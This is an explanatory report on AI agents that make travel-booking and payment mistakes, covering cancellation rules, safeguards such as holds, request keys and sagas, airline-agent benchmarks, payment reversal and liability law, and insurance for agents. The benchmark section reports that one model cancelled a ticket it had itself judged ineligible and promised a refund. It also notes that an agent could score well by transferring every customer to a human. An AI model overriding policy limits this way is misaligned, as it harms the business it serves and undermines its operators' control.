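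The agent books the return flight and the hotel correctly, but it books the outbound flight a day early, for Friday 11 June. Software can easily make this mistake. If a program stores "12 June" as midnight in universal time, that moment is 7 p.m. on 11 June in Chicago, so a careless conversion to local time moves the date back by a day.

The agent books each flight in five steps:

1. Search: it looks for flights on the date it believes the family wants.
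2. Price check: it asks the airline to confirm the fare and the seats, because search results can be out of date.
3. Hold: the airline reserves the seats at that fare for a limited time without payment.
4. Payment: the card issuer approves the charge.
5. Ticketing: the airline issues the tickets, and the fare's rules on changes and refunds now apply.

Suppose the tickets are nonrefundable after the first 24 hours, and a later change costs $100 per person plus any rise in the fare. The Saturday flight also cost $400 in March. The outbound and return flights are on separate tickets.

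| When the family notices | The fix | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before payment | Let the hold lapse and search again | $0 |
| The morning after ticketing | Cancel for a full refund and buy Saturday seats, now $420 each | $80 |
| A month later | Pay the $100 change fee and a $60 rise in the fare, per person | $640 |
| On Saturday 12 June, after Friday's plane has left | Buy four new seats at $800 each | $3,200 |

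The cost of fixing the mistake rises only a little at ticketing, and only because this airline allows free cancellation for a day. Without that policy, the family would owe change fees immediately, and fixing the mistake the next morning would cost $480.

The agent could message the family a few hours after booking: "You fly on Friday 11 June. Your hotel starts on Saturday 12 June." If they would otherwise have noticed the mistake a month later, the message saves them $560.

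### Why one wrong flight can cost more than its fare

The outbound flight cost $1,600, and replacing it at the last minute costs twice that. The mistake can also affect bookings the agent made correctly.

If both flights are on one ticket, the airline may cancel the return when the family misses the outbound. Four new return seats at $500 each would cost $2,000. If Saturday's flights are full and the family arrives on Sunday, the hotel may treat them as a no-show, give away the room and keep the $2,800. Another week somewhere similar would cost about the same. The total would then be $3,200 + $2,000 + $2,800 = $8,000, five times the price of the wrong flight.

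After a missed flight, the agent should protect the remaining bookings before it shops for new seats. A call to the hotel on Saturday morning may save $2,800, and a call to the airline may persuade it to keep the return flight open. Both calls become less useful with every hour.

### The 24-hour rule in the United States

US rules give travellers a short period to correct a flight booking. The US Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket* explains that, for tickets bought at least seven days before departure, airlines must let passengers either cancel within 24 hours for a full refund or hold a seat at the quoted price for 24 hours without paying.

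The airline chooses which to offer. If it offers only the hold, an agent that pays immediately gives up the family's free day to reconsider. An agent should check the airline's policy before deciding whether to hold or buy.

The rule covers only cancellations, so an airline can charge for moving a ticket to another date or correcting a misspelled name, even an hour after the sale. Cancelling and rebooking may be cheaper, as in the table, but the fare can rise in between.

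The US DOT 24-hour rule doesn't apply to tickets bought through online travel agencies, travel agents or other third parties, although these sellers can offer similar terms voluntarily. Some airlines extend the procedure to agencies. Cathay Pacific, for example, asks its travel agency partners in *US DOT 24hrs Rule* to review how the rule works.

This exception could matter a lot for AI agents. The rule dates from 2011, according to eCFR's *Customer Service Plan*, and doesn't mention software that buys on a traveller's behalf. A ticket that an agent buys on the airline's own website, using the family's account, is probably a direct purchase, but one it buys through an online travel agency isn't. If more airlines follow United and ban agents from booking with them, agents may buy more tickets through sellers that don't have to offer the free day.

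India's rule is more generous in some ways. Deccan Chronicle's *DGCA Allows Free Ticket Cancellation Within 48 Hours Of Booking* reports that since 26 March 2026, passengers have had 48 hours to cancel or change a ticket without a fee, though they still pay any difference in fare. The family could move its flight to Saturday. The rule doesn't cover domestic flights leaving within seven days of booking or international ones leaving within 15. NewKerala's *DGCA's 48-Hour Free Cancellation Window for Airline Tickets Starts 2026* adds that airlines must correct names free of charge within 24 hours, and that the 48-hour period applies only to tickets from airlines' own websites. By that account, India leaves the same gap for third-party bookings as the United States.

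Airlines have more protection from their own mistakes than travelers do. An airline that accidentally lists a first-class seat for $1 can cancel the bookings, although it must refund the tickets and reimburse reasonable costs such as a nonrefundable hotel. A family whose agent picked the wrong date has no similar right to cancel the purchase after the first day.

### Checking the details and holding before paying

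A mistake costs least to fix if it is found just before payment, when the agent can show the family the dates, names and total price.

The agent should include the day of the week with each date, because people often plan by weekday. Software can also compare the bookings. Here, the family lands on Friday but the hotel booking starts on Saturday, which a simple check would flag. The check should use the arrival date, since an overnight flight lands the day after it leaves. A mismatch should prompt a question rather than block the booking, because the family might be spending Friday night with friends.

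A travel-booking agent can book the wrong date even when the conversation seems to go well. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes a simulated customer who wanted to fly back on 27 May. The agent replied that this wasn't possible, then changed the return to 28 May and added a bag.

The names on a booking should match the passengers' identity documents. The agent should copy the names from a saved profile that the family has checked, not from the conversation.

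US sellers must currently display the full fare, including taxes and fees, more prominently than any breakdown. In July 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed repealing this requirement, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Repeal Obama's Airfare Transparency Rule* (Maharishi, 2026). If the rule is repealed, an agent that compares advertised fares could choose a flight that looks cheaper but costs more once taxes and fees are added. The agent can avoid this by asking for the final total during the price check.

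A hold gives the family time to look at all this. It is safer than buying first and relying on free cancellation, because a forgotten hold lapses without charge, whereas the family would be left with a wrong ticket if they forgot to cancel it. The drawback is that they may lose a good fare if they forget to confirm a correct booking.

In both Google's AI Mode and ChatGPT Wallet, the customer reviews the purchase at payment, the last step before ticketing. But if the agent makes the family's three bookings as separate purchases, each review screen will look reasonable, because the conflict between Friday and Saturday is visible only when the flight and hotel are seen together. A service that can book whole trips, such as Booking Holdings' Vayo, is better placed to show both on one screen.

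### Preventing duplicate bookings

Suppose the agent submits payment for the four outbound seats and the connection drops before the airline replies. The agent can't tell whether the payment went through. If it tries again, it may buy eight seats, but if it gives up, the family may have none.

A unique request key prevents a repeated request from charging the card twice. It resembles the order identifiers that tastytrade recommends, but here the seller's system checks the key. The system stores the key with the result of the first request and returns that result if another request arrives with the same key.

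The details matter:

- The software must save the key before it sends the first request. Otherwise a crash could wipe it, and the restarted agent would create a new key and buy the seats again.
- Four seats on one flight need one key, however many times the agent tries to buy them.
- If a request reuses a key with different details, such as a new date, the seller should reject it. A corrected booking is a new purchase and needs its own key.

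Not every seller supports request keys. Without one, the agent should look for an existing reservation under the family's name before it tries again, and ask a person if it can't tell. It should also wait for a ticket number before it treats the flight as booked.

### Undoing completed steps in reverse

A trip is useful only if all its parts work together. If the agent books both flights and then finds that the hotel is full, the family has $3,200 of flights and nowhere to stay.

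Programmers handle this by pairing each step with another that undoes it, a design they call a saga. For example, booking a flight is paired with cancelling it, and holding a room with releasing it. When a later step fails, the software undoes the completed steps in reverse order. Here, it would cancel the return flight and then the outbound flight. The order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. An agent should cancel an airport transfer before the flight, for instance, while it still has the flight details that the transfer company may ask for.

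Undoing a step doesn't always get the money back. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which generates practice tasks for agents, includes a travel system where nobody can cancel a ticketed flight or a confirmed hotel. Real bookings are usually less strict, but some nonrefundable ones are nearly as strict.

The order of the steps therefore matters as much as the ability to undo them. The agent should start with the steps that are easiest to reverse and leave nonrefundable purchases until last. For the San Diego trip, it could reserve a hotel room with free cancellation, hold both flights, check that the dates match, and only then pay for the flights. If it then couldn't book the flights, it could cancel the room for free.

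Cancellations can fail too. The agent should record each one, retry it with the same request key if it gets no reply, and tell the family if a booking is still in place. If there is time, it should ask the family before cancelling anything. If the hotel is full, for example, most families would rather stay at another one nearby than lose their flights.

Before the agent corrects the Friday flight, it must confirm that the free-cancellation period is still open, or the family could end up paying for both flights. It should then usually buy the Saturday seats before canceling the Friday ones, because the last Saturday seats might sell in between. The family would have an extra $1,680 on its card until the refund arrives, and an airline that owes a refund on a card payment has seven business days to issue it.

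### How agents do on airline tests

The main public tests of these skills come from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that puts an AI agent in the role of an airline's customer service representative. It simulates an airline with 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and includes 50 tasks such as changing a flight or cancelling a trip. A second language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy to follow, tools for searching and changing bookings, and a tool that transfers the customer to a human.

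The agent passes only if it leaves the airline's database in exactly the expected state and gives the customer any required information, such as a total price, and it gets no partial credit otherwise.

*ReIn* (2026) reproduces the benchmark airline's cancellation policy, which has jumps like those in the family's trip. Customers can cancel any booking within 24 hours. After that, an economy passenger needs travel insurance that covers the reason, unless the airline cancelled the flight. Once a passenger has flown any part of the trip, the agent can no longer cancel it and must transfer the customer to a human.

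Scores have risen a lot. In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, completed 35.2% of the airline tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) recorded 54% for Claude Opus 4.1 on the original tasks. On the newer version, τ²-bench, OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* ranks GPT-5.1 first, at 80.0%, as of 20 November 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 88% in *GRADUS* (2026). Part of the gap between those two results may come from the model that simulates the customer, since OpenRouter notes that changing that model shifts the scores.

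Agents do worse when the customer speaks instead of typing, but the gap is narrowing quickly. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* reports that text agents that reason before answering score about 85% on the company's own benchmark, and that the best voice agents improved from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026.

### Repeated trials

Yao and colleagues also introduced a stricter score, pass^*k*, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is

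C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. An agent that succeeds in three of four trials averages 75%, but its pass^2 is only 3 ÷ 6, or 50%.

Across airline, retail and telecom tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 90% on single attempts and 82% when it had to succeed on all three attempts at the same task. If every attempt had the same independent chance of failure, the second figure would be about 73% (0.9³). It is higher because the model fails repeatedly on some tasks and completes most of the others reliably.

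Agents with similar average completion rates can differ a lot in consistency. Princeton's *Benchmark* uses 26 of the original airline tasks, leaving out those with faulty answers or unclear instructions. The most accurate agent completed 83.1% of the tasks and scored 0.77 for consistency, on a scale where 1 means the same outcome every time. Another completed 78.5% but scored only 0.50.

### What the airline scores leave out

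Some failures come from the test rather than the agent. Cao (2026) found in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* that seven of the 50 τ²-bench airline tasks depend on parts of the policy that reasonable people could read in different ways. Without those tasks, GPT-5's score rises from 60.0% to 64.5%.

One of these gaps would affect the San Diego family if it had bought the cheapest tickets. The benchmark's policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket, but it allows an upgrade to a better cabin, where flights can be changed. It has no rule on whether a passenger can upgrade and then change the date. Some agents tried this and others refused. In the two tasks that depend on it, three models succeeded in seven of 24 attempts. The newer τ³-bench revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, but Cao points out that it accepts the workaround in one of these two tasks and rejects it in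 the other. Whether an agent can correct a wrong date may therefore depend on which model is used, and partly on luck.

Cao found no affected tasks in the benchmark's online shop, where the software enforces most of the rules. The airline's booking tools don't check whether a passenger is entitled to cancel, so the agent is the only safeguard. OpenRouter describes a run in which GPT-4o-mini determined that a ticket didn't qualify, cancelled it anyway and promised a $208 refund. In another run, the same model correctly refused to cancel.

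Code could block such a cancellation. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) had a language model turn the airline's policy into 16 rules that reject forbidden changes before they reach the booking system. The rules passed 32 of 33 hand-written checks. This suggests a company can automate much of the enforcement, although a person still has to decide what an ambiguous policy means.

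The benchmark is also a poor test of when to involve a person. *Veritas* (2026) found 24 airline tasks where the database should stay unchanged, usually because the agent should refuse. The automatic check can't distinguish a correct refusal from doing nothing. An agent that immediately transferred every customer to a human could pass many of these tasks, and the score wouldn't show whether any transfer was necessary. The check also doesn't confirm that the agent asked the customer before making a change.

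The top 20 entries on OpenRouter's leaderboard all score between 76.7% and 80.0%. When so many different models score nearly the same, flaws in the tasks or the simulated customer are probably lowering some of the results. The failure rate of about 20% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a good agent would get an ordinary booking wrong, especially since the tasks include many awkward requests that most travellers never make.

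### When an airline's chatbot gives the wrong answer

A family's agent may also have to rely on an airline's own AI system for information about changes and refunds. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, dealt with wrong advice of this kind.

Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot said that travellers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. Another page on the airline's website explained that its policy didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused a partial refund.

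Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also found that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision wouldn't help the San Diego family, because the airline sold the Friday flight that the family's own agent ordered. A card dispute would be difficult for the same reason. But if the airline's chatbot had promised a free change to Saturday, the family could make an argument like Moffatt's. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, so an agent that relies on an airline's promise should save a copy of it before acting.

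## Can a mistaken payment or trade be undone, and who bears the loss?

Whether anyone can undo a transaction depends mainly on the system that processed it. A family whose agent books the wrong flight can at least call the airline, but if the agent sends $5,000 to the wrong account, the bank may have no power to take the money back and the recipient may not respond. When nobody can undo the transaction, the agent's owner usually bears the loss, though banks, card companies and AI developers are now arguing over whether the owner should.

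### Reversal windows in the United States

| Method | Who can reverse it | How long | On what grounds | Largest single transaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The cardholder's bank, through a chargeback | Usually 120 days from the purchase or expected delivery | Fraud, non-delivery, wrong goods, wrong amount, duplicate charge | The card's credit limit |
| Bank debit | The customer's bank, or the company that collected the money | 60 days for a consumer's bank, five banking days for the company | Bank: not authorised, or not on the agreed terms. Company: duplicate, wrong amount or wrong account | $1 million for same-day debits |
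| Wire | The recipient's bank, if it agrees | No fixed period | Duplicate, wrong recipient or too much money | Just under $10 billion |
| Instant payment | The recipient, if they agree | No fixed period | Any, but the return is voluntary | $10 million |
| Exchange trade | The exchange, at a broker's request | Usually 30 minutes to apply | A price far from the market's | None in the cancellation rules |
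| Blockchain transfer | The recipient or, for some tokens, the issuer | No fixed period | Whatever they accept | The wallet's balance |

A chargeback is a forced refund, in which the cardholder's bank takes the money back from the shop's bank. Cardholders have plenty of time to request one, but nearly all the grounds concern something that the shop or a thief did wrong. If a shop charges a card twice for one bag of cat litter, the cardholder should win. But if an agent orders 480 bags by mistake and the shop delivers them, the shop has done what it agreed to do. The same is true of an airline when an agent books a flight for the wrong weekend. For mistakes like these, the seller's return policy is often more useful than a chargeback, because the buyer doesn't have to show that anyone was at fault.

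In a bank debit, a company takes money from a customer's account with the customer's permission. If a gym has permission to take $50 a month but takes $500, an individual customer has 60 days to get the money back through the bank. A business customer has only two banking days. Neither would have a good claim if their AI agent had signed them up for the wrong gym.

A wire is final once the recipient's bank accepts it. After that, the sender needs the cooperation of that bank and, in practice, of the recipient. The law generally requires people to return money they received by mistake, but the sender may have to sue for it. Citibank took more than two years to settle with the last of the lenders it had overpaid in the Revlon case. Consumers who send money abroad have a little more protection, since they can usually cancel within 30 minutes if the money hasn't yet reached the recipient.

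### Up to $10 million in seconds

Instant payments are as final as wires and arrive within seconds at any hour. The two U.S. networks for them are the Federal Reserve's FedNow and RTP, which is run by a company that large banks own. RTP raised its limit to $10 million per payment in February 2025, and FedNow did the same that November. RTP's limit was $25,000 when it opened in 2017, so the largest irrevocable payment it can carry is now 400 times as large.

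Banks can set lower limits for their own customers, and they generally do for private individuals, so the network's $10 million limit matters mostly to companies whose agents pay suppliers. If such an agent read a $95,000 invoice as 9,500,000 cents and then sent that number as dollars, the $9.5 million payment would be within the limit. A regular supplier would probably return the excess, but a stranger might move the money elsewhere before anyone noticed.

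An owner can reduce *L*, the loss from a mistake, by choosing how the agent pays, without making the agent more accurate. Letting the agent use instant payments only for suppliers the company already knows, and a card for everyone else, costs little and leaves some way to recover a mistaken payment.

### When an exchange will cancel a trade

US stock exchanges can cancel trades they judge to be clearly erroneous. The broker has to apply, normally within 30 minutes of the trade, so a private customer who spots a mistake must first persuade the broker to do so. The exchange then compares the trade's price with a reference price, usually that of the last trade before the mistake.

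Outside the main trading session, the gap must be at least 20% for a share priced up to $25, 10% for one between $25 and $50, and 6% for one above $50. If an agent spends $50,000 one evening on $20 shares and pays 19% too much, the trade stands and the agent's owner loses nearly $8,000.

Exchanges have reviewed very few trades made during the main session since 2022. They rely instead on price bands, which prevent trades at prices outside them and trigger trading pauses. Trades within the bands stand, with exceptions for cases such as a fault in the exchange's own systems.

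Relief depends only on the price, so an owner gets none if their agent pays the market price but buys 200 shares instead of $200 worth, or buys the wrong company's shares. Most mistakes that worry owners are of this kind.

The rules for cancelling trades are strict because a cancellation also affects the other party. Someone who sold shares in good faith may have already spent the money on other shares. If the sale were cancelled, they would have to take back shares they no longer want, perhaps after the price has fallen. If exchanges cancelled trades easily, nobody could rely on a trade until the period for objections had passed.

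Most mistaken trades stand, even when the error is very large. After the flash crash of May 2010, exchanges cancelled only trades at prices at least 60% away from those just before the plunge, so an investor who had sold at 55% below the earlier price got no relief. In Knight Capital's case, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks Knight had traded, those whose prices had moved by 30% or more. The threshold was that high partly because so many stocks were involved, so Knight got less relief per trade than it would have if the malfunction had affected fewer stocks.

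### Paxos and the 300 trillion dollar tokens

On a blockchain, too, whether a transaction can be undone depends on who controls the ledger or the token. Paxos issues PYUSD, PayPal's stablecoin, a token designed to stay worth one dollar. On 15 October 2025, Paxos accidentally created 300 trillion PYUSD during an internal transfer, nominally worth more than twice the world's annual economic output. It destroyed the excess about 22 minutes later and said that customers' money was safe.

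Paxos could do this because an issuer can destroy tokens as well as create them, and these had never reached a customer. It can also freeze PYUSD in other people's wallets, so it would still have had some options if the tokens had left its control. Citigroup was in a similar position when it credited a customer with $81 trillion, because the money existed only on its own books.

Two years earlier, Paxos made a mistake on a ledger it didn't control, paying a fee of about $500,000 to move roughly $2,000 of bitcoin. Nobody can cancel a confirmed bitcoin transaction, so Paxos had to ask the mining group that had collected the fee to return it. The group agreed, but it could have refused. Most blockchain users always depend on the recipient to return a mistaken payment, as the owner of Lobstar Wilde did after the agent gave away its tokens.

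### Why an agent's mistake may count as authorised

If a consumer payment in the US isn't reversed, who bears the loss depends a lot on whether the payment counts as "unauthorised", because US law protects consumers well against unauthorised payments.

Regulation E sets the main rules for electronic payments from bank accounts, including debit card purchases. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. A consumer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days can lose at most $50.

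There is an exception if the consumer gave another person the means of access, such as a card and its code. That person's transfers then count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank otherwise, even if they go beyond what the consumer allowed. Someone who lends a nephew a debit card for $20 of groceries is liable if the nephew spends $200.

An AI agent with a customer's login looks a lot like the nephew. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* makes the same comparison and concludes that a bank will treat the wrong purchase as authorised. The comparison is imperfect because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) notes that US law can't hold an agent itself responsible. A bank could argue that the agent is the customer's tool,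 so the customer made the payment. A customer could reply that the AI company's software started the payment without authority. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect such cases to test the limits of consumer law.

Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, also caps losses from unauthorised use at $50. But use counts as authorised if the shop could reasonably believe that the buyer was acting for the cardholder, which makes an agent's purchase hard to contest. Unlike Regulation E, Regulation Z lets cardholders dispute goods that weren't delivered as agreed. That would help if the shop sent the wrong item, but not if the agent ordered the wrong one.

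Customers have less protection for mistaken securities trades, because Regulation E doesn't cover share purchases through a broker. The outcome in most of these cases depends on the customer's agreement with the broker.

Under the exception for lent cards, revoking an agent's access isn't enough if the bank doesn't know about it. The owner should also tell the bank in writing that the agent may no longer make payments, which makes later transfers much easier to dispute.

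### The banks' answer

Several large banks have recently tried to settle this question in their customer agreements. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announced an update that took effect on 24 November. According to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), the agreement treats an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". The customer is liable even if the agent misreads an instruction or exceeds its limits, unless a consumer protection law provides otherwise. The bank accepts no duty to check what the customer allowed the agent to do.

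The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that Citibank made a similar change. JPMorgan Chase went further and blocked outside agents that log in with a customer's details. PNC restricted transfers and payments by these agents.

Banks can't use their terms to remove the rights in Regulation E, so these clauses matter most where the regulation is unclear. But the clauses may still discourage customers from making claims. Banks reasonably point out that they can't see what a customer told an agent. PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, wants AI developers to share the responsibility. A New York enforcement attorney argued at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

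California is also examining whether major banks' terms unfairly shift losses to customers who use agents, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (December 2026).

### What a signed mandate proves

Mandates, the signed records of a user's permission, address the banks' complaint that they can't see the user's instruction. If the mandate required a refundable ticket and the agent bought a nonrefundable one, the user can prove that the agent didn't follow the instruction. But if a family signed a cart containing the Friday flight, the airline can prove that the family approved it.

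Wagman, who runs an AI company, points out that the signature can't prove the agent understood the user's preferences, acted in the user's interest or was free of outside influence. If an airline pays an AI company to favour its flights, the user may never know, and every signature will still be valid. Wagman wants agents to have a duty of loyalty like that of financial advisers. OpenAI does not currently take a cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases.

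Records from different companies may not fit together either. In Fortune's example of the unwanted shirt, the shop, the payment company and the AI company can all produce accurate records, but nothing in them links the charge to the task the user set. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also have the government's standards institute, NIST, identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated a task, but it wouldn't expressly require companies to link their records.

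Even a perfect record would show only what happened, so somebody would still have to decide who pays. Wagman suggests assigning the loss in advance to whichever party could have prevented it most cheaply, and gives the example of chip cards. When the card industry introduced them, it made the shop or bank that hadn't adopted the chip pay for certain kinds of fraud, which gave both a strong reason to upgrade.

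This is a good principle, but it will be harder to apply to agents. Anyone can check whether a shop has a chip reader, but in a dispute about a $400 ticket, people can argue for months over whether "the second weekend in May" was ambiguous or the model got it wrong. A workable rule would probably need simple presumptions. For example, the AI company could pay whenever a purchase breaks a precise term the user set, and the user could pay when the instruction was open to several readings.

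### American Express's promise

American Express has come closest to offering such a rule. In April 2026, it announced that it would protect eligible customers from charges caused by an AI agent's error. According to the company's *The next generation of commerce* (2026), the agent must be registered with American Express and must send it the customer's authenticated purchase intent, a verified record of what the customer wanted. The company said the protection would apply "in the future".

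The second condition solves much of the evidence problem, because the card company can compare the purchase with the request. But it also excludes purchases by an agent that operates a browser with a saved card number, and many of the worst mistakes will probably happen in those purchases.

American Express says it will protect both the shop and the customer when neither made an error, which leaves the agent's developer or American Express itself to bear the loss. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that an executive named Gebb acknowledged that the industry hasn't worked out how to handle these cases. In November, Kiplinger described American Express as the only credit card provider offering this kind of protection.

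### The Agentic Risk Standard

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a more ambitious approach called the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for holding and releasing money tied to an agent's work. The rules set in advance who will pay for mistakes, on the premise that mistakes are unavoidable.

The rules depend on what the user stands to lose. If an agent is only writing a report, the most the user can lose is the fee. A third party holds the fee in escrow until an evaluator confirms that the work meets the agreed terms. If the work doesn't meet them, the user gets the fee back.

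Escrow isn't enough when the agent needs the user's money to do the job, as with a currency exchange or a trade. For these tasks the standard adds an underwriter, in effect an insurer. Hua and colleagues use the example of a man who wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars:

1. The user and the company providing the agent sign an agreement that states the task, the deadline and a $2 fee, which goes into escrow.
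2. The underwriter assesses the risk, quotes a premium of 20 cents and asks the agent's company for $1 of collateral.
3. If the user pays the premium and the company deposits the collateral, the $10 is released to the agent.
4. The agent makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt.
5. An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement. If the exchange went wrong in a way the policy covers, the company can lose its collateral and the underwriter reimburses the user up to the policy's limit.

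If the company refuses to post collateral, the job can go ahead only if a human user explicitly accepts the whole risk. When the user's own AI assistant is handling the job, releasing the money requires approval from the assistant and from either the human or the underwriter. Letting an underwriter approve in the human's place is an alternative to asking owners to approve everything, and an underwriter that approves carelessly loses its own money.

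The evaluator is a weak point, and the standard works only as well as the written agreement. A bank receipt can show whether $10 was converted to Canadian dollars by the deadline, but not whether a hotel was "near the beach".

### What the simulation found

Hua and colleagues tested the underwriting part in a simulation of 5,000 jobs. The premium follows this formula:

premium = *p* × (1 − *c*) × *A* × (1 + *λ*)

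Here *p* is the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure, *c* is the share of the amount *A* that collateral covers, and *λ* is the loading, an extra margin for costs and profit. Riskier jobs need more collateral.

Suppose an agent handles $10,000, fails once in 200 jobs and posts 12.5% collateral. With a loading of 60%, the premium is 0.005 × 0.875 × $10,000 × 1.6, or $70. At the simulation's average failure rate of 15%, the premium would be nearly $1,500 even with 38% collateral, which few people would pay.

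With no loading and perfect risk estimates, users took cover on 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended up $1,412 in debt. A 10% loading was enough to make it solvent, and its final balance peaked at $9,431 with a 60% loading. With a 100% loading, users took cover on only 13% of jobs and their losses fell by only 24%.

Underestimating the risk was far more dangerous. When the underwriter failed to identify any of the risky jobs, premiums were so low that users bought coverage for 82% of jobs. Their losses fell by as much as 91% in this part of the test, while the underwriter lost $67,483. The simulation counted those users as fully protected, but a real underwriter would have gone bankrupt and stopped paying long before then.

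The 61% figure also overstates the benefit because it counts the money users lost on failed jobs but not the premiums they paid. And some of the failures disappeared only because the agent's company refused to post collateral and the user gave up. The simulation counts these as prevented losses but doesn't subtract the value of the useful work that was never done.

Hua and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't calibrate the failure rates to real agents. Two other assumptions matter as much. They assumed that every uncovered failure cost the user the whole amount, whereas real mistakes with shares often cost a small fraction of it. They also assumed that failures were independent of one another, which makes the losses much easier to insure than they would be in practice. The results are best read as showing that the parts can work together, but the right premium is still unknown.

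Some of the people behind the standard have a commercial interest in it. Two work at t54.ai, a start-up that publishes the standard's code, and a third is at Virtuals, whose existing system for payments between agents uses similar escrow. The others are at Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind, Columbia and Stanford. In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026), t54's founder, Chandler Fang, argues that the financial system can handle autonomous agents only by passing all liability back to a human. That is broadly true of the banks' new terms, but the argument also favors his company, which is building the alternative.

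### The case for insuring agents

Insurance suits losses that are rare, painful and unrelated to each other. A 1-in-200 chance of losing $500 costs $2.50 on average, and many travellers would pay $4 to avoid that risk. An insurer with thousands of such customers can predict its total claims closely and keep the difference between premiums and claims.

Insurers can also make agents safer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers test agents before covering them and charge less when good safeguards are in place. An owner who gives an agent a dedicated account holding $2,000 would then pay less than one who connects it to their life savings. The paper cites a precedent from 1894, when insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to manage the new hazards of electricity.

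Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which over 90% of business leaders wanted insurance tailored to advanced AI, and about 60% had deliberately slowed their introduction of AI because they feared errors. For now, most cover is accidental. Older policies for cyberattacks or professional mistakes may include an agent's errors only because nobody excluded them. Insurers are starting to add exclusions, so a company might not learn whether it is covered until it makes a claim.

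Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and several co-authors work for insurers or insurance brokers, so they probably favour more insurance. They are still frank about the obstacles.

### Heavy tails and shared mistakes

Insurers may struggle to price this risk because a few very large losses may account for most of the total. Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed. If 999 of every 1,000 claims are for $1,000 and one is for $5 million, the average claim is about $6,000. But an insurer that has seen 500 claims has a 61% chance of not having seen a $5 million claim. In that case, it would estimate the average at $1,000 and charge about a sixth of what it needs.

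More data would normally fix this, but data on agents go out of date quickly because the length of task agents can complete has been doubling every few months and people keep giving them new things to do. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to rely more on tests of the current model than on past claims. They also believe the worst incidents are becoming more severe, but their examples range from invented refund policies to wrongful death suits and are only loose evidence about payments and trades.

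Correlated mistakes are probably the harder problem for insurers. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 agents, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10,000 in a year. If the mistakes are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, totaling $1 million, and will almost never see more than 130. An annual premium of $13 per agent would cover the claims in nearly every year.

If 30,000 of those agents run on the same model and an update makes a tenth of them lose $10,000 each in one afternoon, the claims come to $30 million, or 23 years of premiums. A shared fault on this scale is plausible because, as Trout and colleagues report, three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments. Spreading customers across suppliers may not help much, since Ross and colleagues found that different companies' models are similar.

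Insurers usually handle faults shared by many agents by holding more capital, buying reinsurance (insurance for insurers) or excluding those faults from the policy. Trout and colleagues suggest excluding them for now, at least for losses that begin with a failure at the company supplying the model. That may be the only way to get a market started, but it would leave customers without cover when everyone's agent made the same mistake. They would still be covered for unusual mistakes by their own agent.

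Capping the agent's own account reduces both problems. If an agent can't lose more than $2,000, its insurer won't face a $5 million claim, and even 3,000 losses of that size at once would cost $6 million instead of $30 million. Household agents with capped accounts therefore seem likely to be insurable fairly soon, unlike agents that can sell uncovered options or send $10 million in a single payment.

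## At what amount should a person be asked?

Asking a person to review a transaction is worthwhile when the average loss it prevents exceeds the cost of the person's time. On a $10 purchase it usually doesn't, and on a $100,000 payment it usually does. The point in between where asking starts to pay depends on four numbers:

- *p*, the chance that the transaction is mistaken
- *d*, the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake
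- *k*, the fraction of the amount that the owner loses if nobody catches it
- *c*, the cost of one review

On a transaction of amount *A*, a review prevents an average loss of *p* × *d* × *k* × *A*. It pays when this is more than *c*, so the person should be asked when

*A* > *c* ÷ (*p* × *d* × *k*)

Suppose a review costs $5, or ten minutes of someone's time at $30 an hour. Suppose also that the agent makes a mistake in 1% of transactions, the reviewer catches 60% of mistakes, and an uncaught mistake costs half the transaction amount. A review then prevents more loss than it costs when the amount is above $5 ÷ (0.01 × 0.6 × 0.5), or about $1,670. Reviewing a $500 payment would prevent an average loss of $1.50, and reviewing a $10,000 payment would prevent an average loss of $30.

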